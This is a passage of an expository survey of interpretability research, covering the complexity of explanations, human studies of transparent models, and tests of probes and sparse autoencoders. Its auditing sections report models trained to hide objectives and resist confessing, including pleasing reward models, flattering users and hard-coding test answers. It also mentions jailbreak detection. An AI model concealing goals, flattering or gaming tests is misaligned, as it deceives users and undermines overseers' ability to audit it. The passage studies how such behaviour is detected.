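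None of these comparisons requires the two models to do the same job equally well. For example, to report whether an odd number of 30 switches are on, a decision tree must test every switch on every path, so it needs 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, end points. A network can do this with 30 hidden units. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree is little help when the tree is that large. (A diagram with rejoining branches can also be small here, but for some other functions it has to be enormous.) The proofs therefore don't show whether to choose a small network or the much larger tree that would replace it.

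### One prediction or the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the analysis from single decisions to the model as a whole. It defines a globally sufficient set as a group of inputs that always determines the output, whatever the other inputs are. In the journal example, this set contains all three inputs, even though two were enough for the accepted paper. The number of formulas decides the outcome when a long paper cites the journal, since the paper then scores 1 with few formulas and −1 with many.

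| Finding the smallest sufficient set | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Linear classifiers | P | coNP-complete |
| Networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The task gets easier for diagrams and networks when it covers every possible input, because a single prediction can have exponentially many sufficient sets that cannot be made any smaller, and a program may have to search through them for the smallest. Bassan and colleagues proved that a whole model has only one such set, which contains exactly the input features that can affect the output in at least one case. A program can find it by starting with all the features, checking them in any order, and discarding any that the rest are sufficient without.

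Linear classifiers lose their advantage over networks here. An input with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the threshold for that weight to push it across. Finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, which involves deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. This gives Wentworth's side limited support. A formula that is easy to use for one case can be hard to understand as a whole, but subset-sum problems are hard only when the numbers have many digits. With weights such as 5, 3 and −2, a program could find the answer quickly even for a long list of inputs.

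### How readable parts become hard to explain together

Developers often improve accuracy by letting several simple models vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) showed in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that this can make the output harder to explain. For a single linear classifier, a program can quickly check whether a set of inputs forces the output. With two linear classifiers, this check is coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest such set is as hard as it is for a neural network.

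Two classifiers can be this hard to explain together when one sets a lower limit and the other an upper limit. Suppose one outputs "yes" when the chosen numbers add up to at least 1,000, and the other when they add up to at most 1,000. Each rule is easy to understand, but both output "yes" only when the total is exactly 1,000, and determining whether any choice of numbers gives that total is the subset-sum problem again.

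Combining models causes less difficulty when the models are decision trees. If the number of trees is fixed, a program can check a sufficient set, find the smallest change or count completions in polynomial time, although finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for one tree. Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there can be any number of them. A few deep trees are therefore a better choice than many shallow ones for a developer who wants explanations that are quick to compute, though someone reading the trees on paper might well prefer many shallow ones.

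More recent work on neural networks also points to interactions between inputs as the source of the difficulty. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results, so each input contributes separately, as in a linear classifier. Earlier researchers had shown that a program can find the smallest sufficient set for such a model with a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although each check can be hard. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this advantage disappears in the worst case if inputs can interact, even if only in small groups with a fixed maximum size. The problem then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks.

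Banning all interactions can make a model less accurate, since the effect of a drug, for instance, may depend on the patient's age. Refaeli and colleagues found two ways to allow some interactions. One is to limit how much the groups overlap. The other is to accept a stricter test of sufficiency, which lets a program analyse each group separately but may produce a larger set than necessary. On nine benchmarks, their methods produced much smaller explanations than standard algorithms, and the models were much more accurate than purely additive ones. Neural networks can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to explain, and developers can partly control this by choosing the structure.

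### Finding circuits inside networks

The questions so far are about a model's inputs and outputs, but Wentworth was asking about its internal parts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the search for circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that produce part of a network's behaviour. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed.

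Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of fast approximation. They obtained similar results for finding a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Some easier searches are fast, such as finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot work without, when the circuit may also contain unnecessary neurons. A program can delete neurons in a fixed order until the output changes, then put the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behaviour barely changes, succeeds mainly at this easier task. That would explain why the circuits it finds are often larger than necessary and sometimes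 fail on inputs outside the original test.

It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. A researcher looking for Wentworth's tree neuron could run the network on photographs with and without trees and compare the activations. Complexity theory cannot show whether the researcher chose the right photographs or the right concept. Adolfi and colleagues studied only neural networks, so their results do not show that the internal parts of a large learned diagram would be easier to find.

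All these hardness results concern worst cases. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle, but a trained network might have a structure that makes it easier to explain. Software called SAT solvers can also solve many NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit searches into a form these programs can handle. They doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing search methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour. Such disagreements could also come from weak methods. To find out whether trained networks are easier, researchers would need to identify what these networks have in common and design algorithms that exploit it.

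## Experiments on how well people understand simple and opaque models

Proofs about computing time do not establish whether a person who can see a model's formula can do anything useful with it. Researchers have studied this by giving people models and measuring three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they trust it appropriately (relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong), and whether they make better decisions with its help.

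Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. A person who knows that a weather app always forecasts sun can predict its every forecast, but knowing this won't help them decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Showing people a model's formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For ordinary apartments, all the models gave the same rounded predictions, so the four groups with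 a model differed only in how it looked to them.

The formula with two inputs was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-input formula were much better at predicting the model's output. The published statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups with a model. People who saw the eight-input formula made larger errors than people who saw no formula.

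Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input one. Both groups were more accurate than people without a model, but they would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because few buyers would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. According to the published statistics, participants who could see a formula stayed roughly $37,000 closer to this prediction than those who couldn't. The effect is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but opposite to what most advocates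 of transparency would expect.

The effect reappeared when 750 new participants saw prices typical of the rest of the country. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed any significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in a visible formula distract people from the apartment itself.

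The researchers, however, had used the formula to design the test. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and worked out which apartments would expose it, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped people looking for faults in advance, even though it slightly hindered people using the model on one case after another.

The hidden model in these experiments was the same kind of linear formula as the visible one, with its weights covered up. The results are evidence about how seeing a simple model's workings affects people, but the experiments didn't test how people work with a neural network.

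### Transparent models and black boxes in public policy

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared models that actually differed in structure. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the property group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

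The two transparent models were a decision tree, shown as a diagram, and a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Some participants saw it alone, and others also saw a chart made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. Each participant used one transparent model and one black box. For each, they predicted the output for one case and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

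Participants did about equally well with both types of model on both tasks, and rated the transparent models as more confusing. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose the same input as most important. Of the 76 who saw the decision tree, 30 chose one input, 24 another and 20 a third. Many people seem to have chosen the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions included a correct ranking of the inputs.

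The comparison is less informative than it sounds because everyone saw that ranking, so even the random forest, the black box, came with a short, readable summary. Each person also made only one prediction per model, and the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. A tree diagram or a formula seems to have given these users little help beyond the summary.

Bell and colleagues also questioned the assumption that developers must give up accuracy to get a model people can understand, which Rudin calls a myth. The best transparent model and the best black box were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy for both tasks. The black box had a clearer advantage in housing when the researchers considered only the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, as an office with few inspectors might. Its precision was 0.85, compared with 0.78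 for the best transparent model. But participants used a random forest instead of that black box, and its precision was 0.78, the same as the decision tree's, so the study did not find a model that was both more accurate and easier to understand.

More recent evidence also suggests that transparent models predict slightly worse than black boxes on data of this kind. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and a transparent additive model scored 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

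### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Even among transparent models, the number of parts is a rough guide to how hard a model is to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed. Participants had to use the rules because they had no prior knowledge of the aliens. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 367. Most of those excluded had failed practice questions.

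The rule sets varied in length, in how often they repeated a condition, and in how many new concepts they introduced. For example, one line might define "restless" as "nervous or hungry", and later rules could refer to aliens as restless.

| Change to the rule set | Approximate extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6 seconds |
| One more option in each rule's output | 2 seconds |
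| One more line | 1 second |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the full condition was written out in each rule. This is surprising, since programmers usually break up long conditions to make them easier to read. Lage and colleagues suspect that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan.

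None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants had passed a test and knew that accuracy mattered more than speed. But people were slower and less accurate when they had to decide whether changing one fact would change the outcome than when they only had to predict it. Someone looking for a model's faults often has to answer the harder kind of question.

### Predicting a model without seeing inside it

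People can also learn to predict a model's behaviour from examples. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed each of 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants didn't know how their algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher, so guessing would have been right half the time.

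The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm accurately if it used a concept that came easily to mind, if that concept was a single idea, and if the algorithm applied it as a person would. Average accuracy was 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. One of the predictable algorithms ranked posts by writing quality, as judged by the large language model GPT-4o, while one of the unpredictable ones counted words such as "I" and "me".

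This is good evidence that people can predict a very complicated system when it does something familiar. It is weaker evidence against simple models, because the researchers hid the simple rules. Anyone who knew that an algorithm counted first-person pronouns could predict its output by counting them, but the full list of GPT-4o's weights would not help a person judging a post.

Some participants also made good predictions for the wrong reasons. Two people who had the pronoun algorithm were almost always right because they gave lower ranks to posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Age happened to correlate with pronoun use in that set of posts, so their method would fail on a new set where it didn't. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people often need to know about a system's internals to detect its errors.

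In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between predicting a system and understanding it. They showed 200 people charts of artificial data and highlighted the part of each chart that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify it. The highlighting overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

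People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was looking for. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. People can therefore fail to understand an accurate explanation, and they may not be able to tell that they have misunderstood when the explanation is poor.

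### Trust and better decisions

Much of the research on trust measures how much people say they trust a system. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, of which 60 relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires. People's answers alone can't establish whether the system deserves their trust.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations of an AI's decisions raised people's perceived understanding and reported trust. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Baer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here, since perceived understanding is often a poor guide to actual understanding. Reported trust can also differ from behaviour. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly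 more confident in the model than people whose eight-input formula was hidden, but they followed it no more closely.

The evidence on decisions is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their 2024 analysis of mostly older kinds of AI found the same pattern, as did the apartment experiments.

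People gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also left out simple predictive models, so their analysis can't show whether a transparent model would have helped more than an opaque one.

Individual experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what the explanation adds. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on judging text. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, apparently because the explanations contained little that readers couldn't see for themselves. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction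 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with one designed to persuade.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies. The recent work is therefore in line with the earlier finding that predicting a model's output, trusting the model and making good decisions with it are different things, but its results conflict on when explanations improve decisions.

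### From small models to large networks

The models people read in these experiments were small. The longest formula in the apartment study had eight inputs, and the longest rule sets had about ten lines. The inputs also had familiar names, such as "bathrooms", so participants did not have to work out what unlabelled parts stood for, which is the central task in Wentworth's argument. Popowski and colleagues used a large language model, but participants only predicted its ratings on a single familiar quality and never examined its internals.

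None of these experiments compared a readable model with a network on the scale of a modern language model, and for tasks such as writing software there is no readable model to compare. The results support using short formulas when people need to predict a model's output or check it for faults, but they don't extend to a formula with a billion terms. The eight-input formula didn't help people, which suggests that seeing a model's workings can stop being an advantage with as few as eight inputs.

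Larger experiments would also be expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. The language model reads an explanation and tries to predict what another model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation. If it can work out the answer from the input alone, its success is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

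## Tests of interpretation methods against known answers and simple baselines

If researchers know the right answer in advance, they can check an interpretation of a large network without having people read the network. For example, they can train a model to behave in an unusual way and see whether an investigator who doesn't know about the training discovers the behavior. They can also compare a complicated method with a simple one on the same task, or apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find.

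Many of these tests concern sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into by early 2025. Sparse autoencoders have usually done worse than simpler methods, though their defenders argue that some of the tests measured the wrong thing.

### Probes, autoencoders and circuit searches

A probe detects a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Researchers train it on a network's activations for a set of texts, each with a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". Training gives each number in the activation a weight, so that the weighted total is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. For a new text, the probe returns that total, usually converted to a probability. A simpler version, called difference in means, subtracts the average activation on harmless texts from the average on harmful ones and uses the result as the weights.

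Researchers call such a list of weights a direction, because it describes one way in which activations can vary. They can also use it for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, to push the text towards the concept.

A sparse autoencoder needs activations but no labels. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a mixture of a few features from a very long list. For each feature j it computes a strength z<sub>j</sub>, which is usually zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction d<sub>j</sub> by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026),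 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training makes as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z<sub>j</sub>|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activation is (2, 2) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). Strengths of 2 on each of the first two directions reproduce the activation exactly. A strength of 2.83 on the third direction alone also reproduces it, apart from rounding. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for the pair and 0.283 for the single direction, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single direction. This is correct if the network uses (0.707, 0.707) as one feature. But if the network stores "red" and "triangle" separately and the two often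 occur together, the autoencoder may wrongly merge them into a single "red triangle" feature.

The features don't come with labels, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes one. The label could be wrong for the reasons Wentworth and McDermott gave.

A circuit search starts with a behaviour, some prompts that produce it and a measure of how well the network performs it. The search removes parts of the network, or estimates the effect of removing them, and keeps those that affect this measure. It returns a small group of connected parts that should produce the behaviour on their own. Some versions connect features, such as those learned by an autoencoder, instead of neurons.

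### Finding hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, teams try to discover a model's hidden aim. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams in their game discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Teams used autoencoder features among other clues. However, Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in the same game, so the result doesn't establish that any team needed an autoencoder.

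Human teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and expressing doubt about laws on AI. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or fictional documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. In each experiment, the agent could chat with the model and use at most one other tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

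The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used another language model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chat assistant. Autoencoders helped little overall. One attempt to steer models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because their answers often included confessions to faults they did not have.

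Autoencoders did help the agent with one behaviour, the doubts about AI laws. On the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, its successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only used prompts.

The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. Its autoencoder features referred to the format of programming problems, a clue that a better investigator might have used, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The prompting tool also had an advantage, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession,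 no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that the researchers could check exactly. Each question listed ten facts, and each model's rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten questions with a model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more.

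The researchers also controlled how the models explained themselves. Some models learned to give their true rule, some learned to give a false one, and some learned no explanation.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
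| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which is related to the slope calculation used in training, estimates how much each fact in the question influenced the answer. It was the most accurate tool, except when the model explained itself truthfully and reading the explanation worked better. Autoencoders and circuit tracing added no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that autoencoder scores were no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from the others. The autoencoder features seemed to describe the contents of the question rather than how the model used them.

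This is a clear but small success for looking inside a network. On the models without explanations, relevance patching scored 79.7%, while a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%. The program had an advantage, because it was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

An artificial behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained the same quirk into small models in seven ways, and adjusted the training so that most versions of a model displayed it about equally often. They then applied four methods of reading the models' activations.

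The methods often worked much better on some versions than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find when the model had learned them from another model's answers. Autoencoders gave so little useful signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

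The planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to display its behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven models passed, and the paper's method, which further trains a limited number of weights, worked on all of them.

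Autoencoders have also succeeded on planted objectives. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden aims, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They trained autoencoders on the part of each model's activity that a set of reference features could not reproduce. Suppressing the features they found reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to none, and ordinary responses remained free of it. This is strong evidence that the features controlled the behaviour. But the researchers had prompts known to trigger each aim, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

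If planted behaviours are unusually easy to find, good scores on them will overstate how well a method works in practice. Poor scores are harder to dismiss because, as Zhong and colleagues argue, a method that fails on a ten-fact decision rule is unlikely to succeed on something more complicated.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

Another kind of test compares ways of detecting a concept that people can recognise, or of adding it to a model's writing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 concepts and two language models. The concepts came from existing labels for autoencoder features, so the autoencoders should have had a feature for each one.

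| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Low-rank fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting a small set of added weights. To score steering, a language model rated each text on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. A low rating on any of these sharply lowered the score.

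The two autoencoder rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That was still barely better than counting words, which requires no access to the network, and steering did not improve. The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept isn't necessarily one that the model uses to write about it.

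Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended autoencoders by improving the feature labels. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best 50 matches from each forum. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as low-rank fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. They consider prompting an unfair comparison because the models were trained to follow instructions. They also describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for confirming that a label is right.

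Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that autoencoder features can steer a model. But they started with the features and kept those that matched a tag well, so the result does not show that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs. Someone who only wants a model to write about baseball will still do better by asking it to.

### Classifying difficult data

If autoencoders break activations into meaningful concepts, a classifier using a few of those concepts might learn from less data or be less easily misled by coincidences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They made the tasks harder by limiting the data, making one answer rare, changing some labels at random or testing on a different kind of text.

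They tested whether adding autoencoder classifiers would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of classifier. For each task, they selected the method that did best on a validation set and measured its accuracy on new examples. With plenty of good data, this procedure selected autoencoders for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons with a standard probe, they also did worse on average with wrong labels and unfamiliar text.

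For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on AxBench's detection scale. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature responded to the English words rather than the idea.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that weak baselines could make autoencoders look useful. Autoencoder classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last word of a text. The autoencoder classifiers won on 19.6% when they could use the whole text and the baselines still read only the last word. That share fell to 8.7% after the researchers built a baseline that could also use the whole text.

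Autoencoders were more helpful for finding faults in the data. One feature detected ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical in a standard dataset. An ordinary probe found many of the same errors, though the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* added that future autoencoders might be useful even if current ones were not.

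Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for classifiers that recognise harmful requests. They trained the classifiers on data that included requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, then tested them on different jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers that used several autoencoder features did almost as well on familiar data but generalised worse, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. After these and other negative results, the team moved most of its effort to other methods.

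Marks objected that this was a poor test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a classifier generalise much better, and he saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. He expects it to be more useful when researchers cannot collect examples that isolate what they care about. For instance, it may be hard to assemble data that separates answers based on what a model represents as true from answers based on its predictions of what people believe.

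Marks's example of a success was a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. Researchers could find and remove the gender-related features without gender labels. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the result less impressive. One of the Google DeepMind researchers doubted that such situations would arise often, since people could create the missing data instead of putting the same effort into interpretability. Marks's argument weakens the conclusion that autoencoders failed to find real concepts, but he didn't give a case where they were the best tool.

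### Random networks and competing explanations

Many early evaluations of autoencoders measured how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations and how well a language model could describe its features, but did not compare autoencoders with other methods. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores on such measures mean that the features are real.

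The first test used artificial activations made by mixing 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Missing rare features is a serious problem for anyone searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

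Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of the autoencoders at, or close to, random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be described and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one of the partly random versions let each feature's direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The comparison is better evidence that the usual scores are too easy to achieve than that trained features are meaningless.

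In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In many settings, autoencoders scored similarly whether they were trained on activations from the random model or from a trained one. A likely reason is that even a random network preserves some of the patterns in text. A feature that responds to the word "court" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about law. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a control and measuring how abstract the features are.

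A method can also find real structure in a trained network without finding the only correct explanation. Suppose a tiny network decides whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. It has four hidden neurons, which output 1 under the following conditions and 0 otherwise:

- neuron 1: at least one switch is on
- neuron 2: both switches are on
- neuron 3: only A is on
- neuron 4: only B is on

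The network adds neurons 1, 3 and 4, subtracts neuron 2, and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 1. The total is 2 when one switch is on and 0 when neither or both are on.

If a researcher removes neurons 3 and 4, the network still gives the right answer in every case, and the explanation is that it detects at least one switch and rules out both. If the researcher removes neurons 1 and 2 instead, the answers are still right, but the explanation is that the network detects each switch on its own. Each circuit is sufficient, neither can be made smaller, and they share no neurons. A circuit search that stopped at either one would give an incomplete account of the network, even though it has only four hidden neurons.

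Autoencoders have a similar problem, since two training runs can produce different lists of features. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found autoencoders highly sensitive to their settings and random starting weights. One of the Google DeepMind researchers concluded that autoencoders are more like clustering methods than a way to discover the "true" features of a model. Marks largely agreed, but he had never expected a complete and exact list and thought approximate explanations should already be useful. The lack of a unique answer is a much bigger obstacle for people who hope to prove a model safe by listing everything it represents.

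### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025), whose neurons have few connections, avoid some of this difficulty by changing the network instead of the method used to study it. When researchers tested small circuits in these networks by removing everything else, simple behaviours survived.

This method takes at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally capable model. That is roughly the gap between one numbered GPT model and the next, so a developer using it would have to accept a much weaker model or spend far more on an equal one. The researchers concentrated on making the method work, and more efficient code might reduce the cost. Relaxing the limit on connections would also reduce it, but would make the network more tangled.

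A small readable model could still be useful for research if it worked like larger ones. But a network with few connections may solve a problem differently from one with many. Passing the removal test doesn't show that they work the same way, since two different circuits passed it in the four-neuron network.

### Where interpretation has helped most

Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, said that autoencoders were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, the team used autoencoders to discover that harmful and harmless requests in its training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Without that discovery, its ordinary probes might have learned to detect brackets. But when researchers already knew what concept they wanted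 to detect or change, probes and simple steering worked better.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a similar use in safety testing. Researchers look for features that might explain why a model behaved worryingly in a conversation. Even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of which concern only grammar or particular words. To reduce this number, researchers tried training the autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The usual features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the new autoencoder concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

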